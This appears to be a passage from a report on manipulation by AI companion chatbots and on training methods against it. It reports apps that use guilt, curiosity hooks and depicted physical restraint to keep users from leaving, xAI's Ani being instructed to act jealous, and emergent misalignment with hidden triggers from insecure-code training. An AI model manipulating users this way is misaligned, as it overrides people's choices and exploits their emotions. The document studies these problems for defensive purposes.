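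In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a typed chat, and rated it again. Their partner was either a person or one of several leading models, and the researchers did not tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved it.

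| Human persuaders | Shift in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They still lost after another eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and looked at what it would have written in their place.

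The experiments suggest that the AI outperformed the champions because it wrote more and faster, rather than because it understood people better. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, and their ratings of how understood they felt fell by about 7.

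So the AI probably won mostly by making many arguments, and less through insight into the other person. But the researchers had instructed the models to persuade by providing information, so the experiments don't show what a model could achieve if someone told it to exploit a person's loneliness or guilt.

The number of claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. If people can't tell when a chatbot is misleading them about policy, they may also fail to notice when it misrepresents someone close to them.

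The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic. The canvassers may have been at a disadvantage in a typed chat, where participants couldn't see or hear them.

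Most of these effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could not detect a remaining effect from the human persuaders, or any effect on a new donation. A single conversation apparently has little lasting influence, but Hackenburg and colleagues have not tested repeated conversations, which companion chatbots are built for.

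### When users say goodbye

A user's goodbye is a good test of whether an AI companion respects a refusal. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to have one.

They then collected 200 replies from each of six popular companion apps. For each reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and said it was leaving. Two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was manipulative, for example because it made the user feel guilty or ignored the goodbye.

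| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's main figure, 37.4%, is the average for the first five apps. The apps were responding to a simulated user, although the abstract calls the goodbyes "real." About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Another 13% used language of physical restraint, such as "\*Grabs you by the arm before you can leave\*."

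Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, is the most encouraging case because it shows that a product can offer emotional support and still let people leave. But Flourish differs from the other apps in purpose, characters and business model, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these made the difference.

To test the tactics, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. People who received a friendly farewell stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 further messages on average. Those whose curiosity was provoked with "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages on average. Guilt and restraint also kept people longer, though less effectively than curiosity.

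The researchers read 250 conversations in which someone had kept writing after a manipulative reply. About three quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and they were not staying because they enjoyed the conversation. Many were being polite. After the chatbot pleaded with one person to stay, that person reassured it and added, "You take care of yourself too."

In another experiment, the promise of "one more thing" worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. This suggests that a chatbot can delay a user it knows very little about, just by exploiting the curiosity and manners that most people bring to a conversation.

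A company also has little commercial reason to give up the curiosity hook, the most effective tactic. People who read a short exchange containing the hook found it more manipulative than a neutral reply, but they were no more inclined to stop using the app. A reply that acted out grabbing the user's arm did make people want to leave. The neutral reply was a rather cold "Okay. That's all for now," which may have made the hook look better.

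### Jealousy in Ani's instructions

In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Ani, an animated girlfriend in its Grok app. Know Your Meme traces screenshots of her instructions to the X user @techdevnotes. A longer unofficial copy, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, describes her as the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend" in a codependent relationship. It also tells her that she is "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and should shout expletives when she feels jealous.

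The text is probably genuine. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* quotes parts of it as xAI's instructions. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok's website later exposed the prompts behind several characters, including Ani. But the unofficial copy is undated, and xAI may have changed the wording since.

One user's experience closely matches the instructions. Carlos, whom Conger interviewed for the New York Times report *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, told Ani that he was married and wanted no more intimate conversations. "She just went berserk on me," he recalled. She swore at him and expressed jealousy, and when he reminded her that she was an AI companion and that this was real life, she seemed insulted.

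Carlos was trying to end the romantic story, but the character continued it. The copied instructions also tell Ani to "avoid asking users if they are comfortable discussing a topic," which may make such misunderstandings more likely.

Other users value these characters. A woman called Vivian told Conger that Valentine, Ani's male counterpart, had made her happier and more creative, and that she had started writing poetry again. She also talked to him every day, sometimes for hours. Comfort and dependence can occur in the same relationship, and we can't always tell them apart by how satisfied the user is.

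### Fiction, instructions and training for engagement

Ani's jealousy has an obvious cause in xAI's instructions, unlike the love declarations of Bing's chatbot in 2023. xAI did not have to explain how a jealous girlfriend talks, because the model had presumably learned that from text. xAI also told Ani not to be afraid to "go full Literotica," after a website of erotic stories. One word can set the style of a conversation only if the model already knows the genre. Fiction probably supplied much of Ani's manner, and xAI chose to use it.

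The companion apps' behavior is harder to explain. De Freitas and colleagues talked to randomly selected popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI. Kieserman and colleagues found that descriptions of popular Character.AI characters often include jealousy or obsession. Some of the possessive goodbyes may therefore come from a character's description, which a hobbyist who likes possessive heroes could have written. The asterisks around "grabs you by the arm" are also typical of written role-play, where they mark actions. They are a clue to the style's origin, but they don't establish what the company trained its model on.

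Very little is publicly known about the role-play text behind these products. Conger notes that AI companies can use chatbot conversations for training, and one Ani user told her he was talking to Ani every day to help Musk improve the product. If a company trains on such chats, a companion that keeps people talking will produce more examples of its own behaviour.

Training for engagement is another possible cause. If a developer rewarded a model for every extra minute a user stayed, the model could learn the curiosity hook by trial and error, much as the game-playing agents learned to deceive. App companies have a motive to train models this way, since they earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising. But that motive doesn't show that they did so, and the goodbye study did not examine how the models were trained.

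Some pressure to stay comes from the app around the model, and would remain even if the model behaved perfectly. Ani and Valentine reward long conversations with points, and Ani has an "affection system" in which the user's choices affect whether she blushes or sends a heart, according to Euronews (2025). Common Sense Media (2026) criticises Grok's relationship levels, its "streaks" that unlock special clothing, and notifications that invite users to continue a sexual scene.

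The instructions are the easiest cause to test, because a developer could delete the lines about jealousy and repeat the same conversations. Separating the effect of fiction from the effect of training for engagement would again require versions of the model trained with and without each. Measuring the effect of fiction may be the least urgent, since a company can rewrite a character's instructions in an afternoon.

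### Rules for companion chatbots

China has introduced some of the most direct rules on emotional dependence. Five government agencies published the Interim Measures on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Just Security reports that the rules apply to services for the Chinese public that imitate a person's personality and sustain an emotional relationship. Ordinary customer service and question-answering tools are exempt.

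Xinhua (2026) reports that companies must detect emotional distress, intervene in a crisis, limit excessive use and give users control over their personal data. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* notes that Article 19 requires a convenient way to leave. These duties concern what the service does to the user, so they apply whether the model learned a possessive reply from a novel, was instructed to give it or was rewarded for it.

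An easy way to leave may not be enough by itself. Alex Cardinell, the founder of the companion company Nomi AI, told Conger that users can withdraw consent safely "by just closing the app." But in the experiment with Jessie, people stayed to hear the "one more thing" even though a prominent button for ending the conversation appeared as soon as the chatbot had answered their goodbye. Article 19 will do more to prevent this if regulators treat a typed goodbye as a request to leave that the chatbot should honour.

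California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026, and focuses on disclosure and safety. Operators must make clear that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and they must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. These reminders may help a teenager who has lost track of time, but they wouldn't stop a chatbot from pleading with an adult who wants to go to bed. Disclosure wouldn't tell that adult anything new, since the adult already knows the chatbot is an AI, as did everyone who stayed to hear what Jessie had to say.

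American officials have also focused on children. In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general wrote to xAI, Meta and ten other companies, urging them to protect children from erotic AI content. Age limits are a sensible response to that problem, but Carlos and the participants in the goodbye experiments were adults.

Any rule about goodbyes will also have to allow for emergencies. China requires chatbot services to intervene in a crisis and to let users leave easily. These duties can conflict when a user who has been writing about suicide says goodbye, because intervening may require the chatbot to keep talking. The service would then need to judge accurately what the user means, using much the same insight that a manipulative companion would use to keep them online.

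## Removing, labelling or isolating harmful material

A developer wants an assistant to recognise what a man is doing when he checks his girlfriend's phone, but never to treat a user that way. The oldest way to control what a model learns is filtering, which means removing chosen documents from the text before training. Developers have long used it against obscenity and insults, and the side effects are relevant to whether they should use it on love stories.

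### Blocklists and toxicity filters

C4 is a collection of English web pages from April 2019 that many developers have used for pretraining. Its makers dropped every page that contained any word from a public list of "bad" words, including "sex." The list's original purpose was to keep obscenities out of a search engine's suggestions.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) sorted 100,000 of the pages the list had removed into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual, and others dealt with medicine, law or politics. Using a statistical model of dialect, they estimated that the list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The list was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation, including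 harmless ones about same-sex marriage and dating. A model trained on the remaining pages had less material about how gay couples meet and marry, so the filter probably added a distortion of its own.

The list also removed a disproportionate share of long texts. According to Dodge and colleagues' counts, it removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or under 8%, but 21% of the words. The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed. A single listed word is enough to exclude a novel of 100,000 words. Yet the list would still miss the companion chatbot's possessive reply to the lonely widow.

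Later filters scored whole documents instead of searching for single words. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested one that uses the Perspective API, a tool trained on forum comments to detect insults, obscenity and threats. They pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of text. Removing toxic pages made the models' own writing less toxic, but it also made them worse at recognising toxicity in other text. The strictest filter discarded 39% of C4 and lowered average scores on question-answering tests by 2.7%, though some of that loss may come from having less text. Removing the *least* toxic pages instead gave the best results on every test of recognition.

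Longpre and colleagues also left out one source at a time from the Pile, a mixture of books, web pages, research papers and computer code. Books were the most profane and sexual part of the mixture, yet their text scored well for quality. Leaving them out reduced toxic output by 6.2%, more than leaving out any other source did, and reduced recognition by only 1.3%, but scores on commonsense questions fell by 6.5%. The commonsense figure may be unreliable, because the researchers trained each model only once, and leaving out medical papers lowered the same scores by 5.9%, which is hard to explain. Still, a strict toxicity filter will discard a lot of fiction.

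### Filtering out dangerous biology

Filtering has worked much better on a narrower target. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning facts that could help someone make a biological weapon. They had another model compile a list of technical terms from 24,453 biology documents. Any training document with two or more of these terms went to a classifier, which judged from the whole text whether to remove it. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so the filtering added less than 1% to the training computation. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list caught, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

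The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested them for dangerous knowledge using relatively harmless questions about related biology. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to score each answer separately and so could not compare the options for clues. They showed no apparent loss of general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues next tried to undo the filtering by training the models on the kind of text they had removed. The models were still resistant to relearning the material after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best post-training safeguards could withstand.

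Filtering failed when the prompt included a passage with the answer. The filtered models hadn't learned the facts in training, but they used the passage about as well as unfiltered models did. A companion chatbot trained on text without possessive lovers might likewise pick up possessive behaviour from a user who wrote three pages of it.

Filters aimed at harmful text in general have worked much less well. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters only on pages that scored 0. After the same safety training, this model and an unfiltered one both refused nearly all harmful requests. But after a short period of further training on school maths problems, the unfiltered model complied with 38.8% of harmful requests and the filtered one with 43.8%. Maini and colleagues suspect that the filtered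 model had never learned what unsafe requests look like. Adding new texts about why such requests are harmful helped far more than removing pages.

O'Brien and colleagues tested some of these filtered models and found that they did not consistently resist tampering better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that the results differ from those in biology because filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get from only a small share of documents, but works poorly for propensities such as rudeness or a readiness to comply, which require no special knowledge. They present this as speculation, and the two sets of experiments differ in many ways besides their target. Still, the explanation is sensible, and if it is right, filtering would probably work poorly for possessiveness, which looks much more like a propensity than like precise knowledge.

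### Why a manipulative lover is harder to filter than a recipe

A recipe for a poison is dangerous whether it appears in a thriller, a chemistry forum or a police report, because the steps work regardless of the source. But if a novel shows a man waiting outside his girlfriend's office, the harm depends on how the author treats his behaviour, which may not be clear until the last page. The same chapter could belong to a romance in which she learns to see his waiting as devotion, or to a novel about a woman who gets away from him. A classifier that processes only a few hundred words of the chapter cannot distinguish between the two.

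The scene has no special vocabulary either, only words like "phone," "late," "who" and "love." A keyword list broad enough to catch it would send nearly every novel to the second stage, leaving the classifier to do all the filtering. A model can also misread tone badly. When Maini and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to score an article about a student's motorised sunglasses, which opens with a joke about the earth ending in a ball of fire, the model gave it 4 out of 5 for harm, citing self-harm and radiation. The researchers settled on other classifiers, but a possessive hero is harder to classify than that joke.

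Filtering is also less effective when the harmful material is very common. Suppose 20,000 documents explain a dangerous technique and a filter catches 99% of them. The remaining 200 may be too few for a model to learn the technique well. If 10 million scenes treat jealousy as love, the same filter leaves 100,000, and a model could learn the pattern from far fewer. These figures are invented, but the difference in scale is surely real.

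Even a perfect filter would remove something valuable. In Patrick Hamilton's 1938 play *Gas Light*, a husband manipulates his wife until she doubts her own sanity. The play gave English the verb "to gaslight," which many people now use to describe what a partner did to them. A filter that removed depictions of manipulative husbands would remove this one, along with some of the text from which a model could learn why his wife believes him for so long. An assistant needs to understand that to help someone in her position.

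Some material about abusive relationships does resemble a recipe. Instructions for hiding a tracker in a girlfriend's car are precise, use technical terms and are useful to hardly anyone with good intentions, so filtering should work well for them.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

If filtering weakens recognition, a developer might do better to leave the bad text in and control the model's behaviour later. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested an extreme version of this idea by adding training data from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a reputation for abuse.

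Their reasoning starts from the directions in a model's activations that correspond to concepts. A model has more concepts than it has dimensions to store them in, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure how entangled a concept is by its largest overlap with any other:

$$E_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

Each *v* is a direction with a length of 1. The overlap is 0 if two directions are at right angles and 1 if they lie along the same line. Suppose the direction for hostility has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for strong feeling of any kind. Pushing the activations 10 units away from hostility also pushes them 8 units away from strong feeling, so the model becomes dull as well as polite. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect is 2 units.

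In a tiny artificial network, the researchers found that a pattern rare in the training data became more entangled than common ones, and that adding examples of it reduced the entanglement. They inferred that a model trained on clean text may have only a muddled concept of toxicity, which would be hard to suppress without damaging the model.

They then trained a series of language models with about a billion parameters. Every model had the same amount of text from C4, and the share of 4chan rose from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 points. The researchers tested how well a simple classifier could tell toxic statements from harmless ones using the activations of each of the model's 384 attention heads, the units that relate words to one another. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan than with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The average gain was small, but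 a few heads became especially accurate, and those are the ones that matter for steering. Of the 50 words closest to the model's direction for toxicity, about 11 were toxic, compared with 6 in the model without 4chan.

Finally, the researchers steered the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity as the models generated text. Without this steering, models trained on a larger share of 4chan data produced more toxic text. With it, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan data increased, up to a point, and then rose again. Li and colleagues tested a 25% share only to make sure they went past the best amount, and they advise against using that much.

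So a model can become easier to control by learning more about what its developer wants to prevent. This result only indirectly supports keeping novels with manipulative characters, because abuse on 4chan is overt and uses a distinctive vocabulary, while a skilled manipulator sounds kind. The benefit also depends on the steering, and anyone who ran the same model without it would get the more toxic version.

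### Marking good and bad text

A developer can label bad text instead of deleting it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) had an automatic scorer rate each sentence or line of the training text. They put a "good" marker before those that scored above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model learns to predict both kinds of text, each after its own marker. To use the model, the developer starts the text with the "good" marker and prevents the model from producing either marker.

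An invented example shows how labelling compares with filtering. Suppose the training text has 1,000 scenes in which someone mentions an evening out with friends. The partner replies possessively in 400 of them and says to have a nice time in the other 600. Without labels, the model learns to expect a possessive reply 40% of the time. Suppose a labeller then marks 90% of the possessive replies as bad, but also mistakenly marks 5% of the friendly ones. The table also includes a labeller who recognises only shouting and swearing, and so catches 30% of the possessive replies.

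| Possessive replies caught | Possessive replies marked "good" | All replies marked "good" | Possessive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | – | – | 40% |
| 90% | 40 | 610 | 6.6% |
| 30% | 280 | 850 | 33% |

If the developer deleted the "bad" scenes instead of labelling them, the model would learn from the same 610 scenes and would also assign a 6.6% probability to a possessive reply. The labelled model has also learned from the other 390, so it can write a possessive reply for a story that needs one and has a better chance of recognising one in a user's message. Labelling therefore preserves the model's ability to describe such behaviour better than filtering does, without making its usual conduct worse, at least if the model keeps the two kinds of text apart.

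The bottom row applies to both methods. A labeller who misses subtle manipulation leaves the model with nearly the same habits as before. Marking single sentences avoids condemning a whole novel for one scene, but a labeller who sees only the sentence can't tell whether "He only follows you because he loves you" is a villain's excuse or the moral of the book.

Labelling has drawbacks. Ordinary text contains no markers, so it differed slightly from what the labelled models were trained on, and Korbak and colleagues suspect that this lowered their measured ability. Introducing the markers after pretraining also made both ability and behaviour noticeably worse for a time. Maini and colleagues reported that labelling from the start led to less toxic output than adding the labels later, but they tested this in models of around 100 million parameters, which are very small by current standards.

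Maini and colleagues used a single warning marker in their own larger model. They scattered it at random through harmful passages, where it made up 5% of the length, and never put it in safe ones, so the model learned to associate it with harmful text. As the finished model writes, a program checks how likely the marker is to come next after each of several possible continuations. It discards the half with the highest probabilities and chooses from the rest.

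After the maths training that had weakened the other models, this model complied with about 8% of harmful requests. A model given the warning marker only in later training complied with about 30%. The researchers conclude that labels should be introduced in pretraining. They may be right, but the second model had apparently gone through standard pretraining, without the first model's other safety texts, so the timing of the labels may not explain the whole gap.

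A companion chatbot could use such an alarm to detect possessive goodbyes if somebody labelled enough examples. Tags on Archive of Our Own could supply some of the labels. The writers who add these tags know how their stories end, which is information that a classifier given only one chapter lacks.

### Asking for the bad trait during training

Harmful examples can also enter during post-training, for instance if a company trains a companion chatbot on its users' old chats. Inoculation prompting is a method for helping a model learn from such examples without adopting their faults. The developer gives each training example an extra instruction to show the bad trait, and leaves that instruction out when people use the model.

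*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) applied this to the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment, training models on it with the added instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." When tested without that instruction, the models very rarely showed the broad malice that such training usually causes. The likely reason is that the instruction already accounts for the bad answer, which also explains why training on insecure code does little harm when the prompt requests it.

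Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this explanation into a small mathematical model. In simplified form, it is

$$\text{what remains to be learned}=T^*-T(s)$$

Here *T\** is the level of a trait that the training rewards, and *T(s)* is the level the model already shows under instruction *s*. Suppose 90% of the replies in a set of old chats are possessive, and the model's replies are possessive 5% of the time with an ordinary prompt. Training then has to raise that rate by 85 percentage points. If the instruction "You are a jealous boyfriend" already produces possessive replies 80% of the time, training has to add only 10 points.

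The same subtraction applies to good traits, which could be a problem for companions. The developer probably wants the model to learn warmth from those chats. An instruction to play a jealous boyfriend is likely to bring out affection as well as jealousy, and the model would then learn little of either. The developer needs an instruction that elicits only the jealousy. Testing instructions takes little compute because it requires no training. Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions that elicited the bad trait most strongly before training left the least of it afterwards.

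*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts meant to bring out bad medical advice or general malice often failed, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. The researchers wrote ten new versions of one prompt, and the most effective was "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor." For some other traits, no prompt had much effect, so none was much use for inoculation.

The greater weakness is that the model still learns the trait. In the experiments with insecure code, the instruction "You are evil" easily brought the malice back, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. Even "You write *secure* code" had some effect, presumably because it resembles the situation in which the model learned to misbehave. *Conditional misalignment* found the same sort of hidden trigger after other remedies.

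In a companion chatbot inoculated against jealousy, any romantic conversation might trigger the trait, perhaps even one that began with a request for a partner who is never jealous. Inoculation also offers no protection if a company instructs its character to be extremely jealous, as xAI did with Ani, because the method is designed to leave the trait available on request. This availability is useful to a novelist who wants a jealous speech for a character.

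### Steering with persona vectors

A developer can also work on a trait inside the network, without relying on the wording of an instruction. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to do this with persona vectors, the directions that correspond to character traits. The process needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It compares the model's activations when it shows the trait with those when it doesn't, and subtracts one average from the other:

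$$v=\bar h_{\text{trait}}-\bar h_{\text{no trait}},\qquad h'=h+\alpha v$$

Here *h* stands for the activations at one layer of the network, and α controls the strength of the steering. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. The developer tries several layers and keeps the vector from the one where steering works best.

The obvious use is to apply a negative α whenever the model talks to someone. This is quick and needs no retraining, but it may make the model worse at describing jealousy, since the activations that help it write a jealous message could also help it recognise one. A companion with its jealousy turned down might then fail to notice that the man a user is describing is dangerous. It might also become less attentive, which users wouldn't want, because jealousy and attentiveness presumably overlap.

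Preventative steering avoids both problems by applying the vector only during training, with a *positive* α. It works on the same principle as inoculation. Suppose a set of chats would pull the model's activations 10 units towards jealousy. If the developer uses the vector to supply those 10 units, the model can fit the chats without changing its own parameters in that direction. The developer then removes the vector, and the finished model should be about as jealous as it was before. Nothing suppresses its concept of jealousy, so it should still understand the word and the behaviour.

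This is probably the most promising internal method for shaping conduct, though the case for it here rests more on the mechanism than on measured results. OpenAI's experiments with the "toxic persona" feature at least show that such directions affect conduct. Developers can also use a persona vector to measure how training changes a model. If a company trained a companion chatbot on last month's chats and its activations shifted towards possessiveness, the developer could detect the shift before releasing the new version.

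The method works only if the vector captures the right trait. A description such as "possessive" may produce a vector for shouting and accusations, because those are the clearest examples. That vector might hardly detect subtler possessiveness, such as a chatbot that sighs and says it will be fine on its own.

### Confining knowledge to a removable part

*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way to decide where in a network a model stores what it learns. Training normally adjusts all the parameters a little after each batch of text, following a set of numbers called gradients, which indicate how each parameter should change. Gradient routing multiplies these numbers by a mask:

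$$\theta_j\leftarrow\theta_j-\eta\,m_j(x)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_j}$$

In this simplified version, θ is a parameter, *L* is the loss, η sets the size of each adjustment, and the mask *m* is usually 1 or 0, depending on the text *x*. If *m* is 0, the text cannot change θ. A developer could reserve one part of the network for scenes of abusive romance by setting the mask to 0 everywhere else whenever the model trains on such a scene. After training, deleting the reserved part should remove most of what the model learned from those scenes. The mask can apply to single words as well as whole documents, so one paragraph could train two parts of the network.

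*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a refined version on a model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. The researchers compared it with two filters. One removed only the articles classified as biology, so biology in medical articles remained. The other also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which meant losing a lot of harmless knowledge. Deleting the removable part eliminated more biology than either filter did for the same loss of other knowledge.

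It was also less affected by mistakes in the labels. When a biology article had no label, the model still learned from it mostly in the part reserved for biology. The researchers suggest that the process reinforces itself, because once that part is good at biology, new biology tends to go there. This would be very useful for fiction, where labels are bound to miss a lot of quiet manipulation. But the benefit may not carry over, because a gentle manipulator resembles a violent one much less than an unlabelled article about cells resembles a labelled one.

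Removing knowledge after pretraining has been much less durable. O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when it processes dangerous text. Unlike filtering, it made it hard for the model to use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. However, even harmless further training on Wikipedia articles soon made the method ineffective. Filtering and circuit breaking worked better together, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

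A removable part solves a slightly different problem from the one in this section's opening example. Deleting everything a model learned from abusive romances would reduce its ability to describe abuse as well as any tendency to imitate it. A company could keep both versions, using the complete model to check messages for manipulation and the reduced one to talk to users. It could also separate text by speaker, training the removable part on a jealous man's own words and the rest of the model on an advice columnist's account of him. It is unknown whether a network would keep the two apart, since it has to understand the man fairly well to predict what the columnist will say about him.

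### Choosing a method for stories about love

Labelling looks like the best choice for pretraining on fiction. It keeps the scenes that can teach a model what jealousy is like, and it gives the developer some control over the model's default behaviour. Filtering provides stronger protection for a narrow set of facts, but jealousy is so widespread that filtering it out would remove much of the insight and probably leave the jealous habit. For later training on conversations, inoculation and preventative steering have the advantage of leaving the model's understanding intact. Steering seems less likely than inoculation to create a verbal trigger, since it uses no instruction that a user could later repeat, though this is a guess.

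These experiments covered biology, insults, insecure code and compliance with harmful requests. None measured how a model describes a relationship or treats the person it is talking to. Applying the results to love means assuming that possessiveness is a propensity like rudeness, and that people can agree on how to label it. Labellers would quickly agree about a man who secretly reads his girlfriend's messages, but they would have more trouble with a husband who asks his wife to text him when she arrives.

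Researchers could run a first test without pretraining a model. They would take a set of companion chats with many possessive replies and train four copies of an existing model on it, one with no safeguard and one each with filtering, inoculation and preventative steering. To test whether each copy can describe possessive behaviour, they would have it read letters from people with controlling partners and say what was wrong. To test whether it behaves possessively itself, a simulated user would say goodbye to it, once after a conversation about the weather and once after an hour of romance. The second goodbye matters more, because a trait that training had only hidden would be most likely to return then.

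## Adding better stories and teaching reasons

Filtering, labelling and steering all try to limit the harm in existing text. A developer can also add new text that shows better conduct or explains why it is better.

Researchers proposed teaching machines values through stories before today's chatbots existed. Riedl and Harrison (2016) argued in *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* that programmers could never list every harmful thing a machine might do, so machines should learn a culture's unspoken values from its stories. Riedl (2016) wrote in *Computational Narrative Intelligence* that, in a perfect world, humanity would come with a user manual that we could scan into a computer. He proposed using fiction instead, partly because readers can be told what characters are thinking, which nobody can observe directly in life.

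### An agent that pays for its medicine

Harrison and Riedl (2016) tried the idea in *Towards Learning From Stories*, using Pharmacy World, a small simulated town with a house, bank, doctor's office, clinic and pharmacy. An agent has to bring home medicine, preferably a strong kind that requires money and a prescription, but it can also steal what it needs. An agent rewarded only for getting the medicine home would tend to steal it, because that takes the fewest steps.

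To prevent this, the researchers drew a plot graph, a diagram of the events in a normal trip to the pharmacy. It records which events have to come before others and which can't occur in the same story. Their graph allows 213 different stories. The agent earns a reward whenever it moves one of them forward, and the size of the reward depends on how many of the stories contain the event *e*:

$$r(e)=10\times\frac{\text{stories that contain } e}{213}$$

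Every other step costs one point. Suppose buying the medicine takes 30 steps, six of them story events worth 8 points on average. The agent earns 48 points and loses 24, for a total of 24. Stealing takes only 12 steps, but if leaving the house is the only story event among them, the agent earns 10 points and loses 11. Without the story rewards, buying would cost 30 points and stealing 12, so theft would win. (These step counts are invented.)

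After 200,000 practice runs, the agent had learned to buy the medicine. If its first medical examination didn't produce a prescription, it went to the other doctor. If that failed too, it bought a weaker medicine that needed no prescription.

The experiment shows that a reward built from a plot can keep an agent from stealing, but no machine read stories to build that reward. Harrison and Riedl drew the plot graph by hand and matched its events to the simulated town themselves. According to Georgia Tech's 2016 press release about the research, an earlier program, Scheherazade, could assemble such graphs from stories written by online workers.

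The agent also learned nothing about why stealing is wrong. In a comment quoted in a forum post about the paper, Riedl said the system "simply prefers to not steal after reading and emulating the stories it was provided." A plot graph contains only events, so it leaves out the characters' thoughts, which were part of the reason for using stories.

### When the hero is the problem

According to Georgia Tech's press release, the system learns to act like a story's protagonist and not its antagonist. This works for a trip to the pharmacy, but many protagonists are thieves or murderers, and many villains get what they want. The reward formula has no term for right and wrong, so 213 stories about robbing a pharmacy would teach robbery just as effectively. In a romance, the hero is often a man who keeps phoning after being turned down, and an agent rewarded for imitating heroes would learn to do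 the same.

*Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023), a later method from Riedl's group, needs only one story. It converts the story into simple facts, such as "you drink coffee," and rewards an agent in a text game when its actions make the same facts true in its world. The method is partly meant to give game characters different personalities, and one sample story describes a refined man who showers and dresses before breakfast. This is useful for games, but the agent's values then depend entirely on whoever chooses the story.

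Riedl was also aware of a form of reporting bias. News stories about bank robberies describe what made each robbery unusual and leave out what most robberies have in common. He suggested paying people to write about typical events, and using children's books, many of which explain what normally happens at the doctor's or on the first day of school.

### Goofus and Gallant

Children's stories also tend to make clear who is behaving well. *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) used *Goofus & Gallant*, a long-running comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. Each strip shows two boys in the same everyday situation. Gallant always does the proper thing and Goofus never does, so every sentence comes with a label, proper or improper.

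The researchers took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017 and replaced the boys' names with pronouns. They trained several models on half the sentences and tested them on the other half. This training raised BERT's accuracy from 61% to 91%. Twenty people agreed with the comic 82% of the time on the same task, so the model had learned the comic's standards more closely than an ordinary adult knows them.

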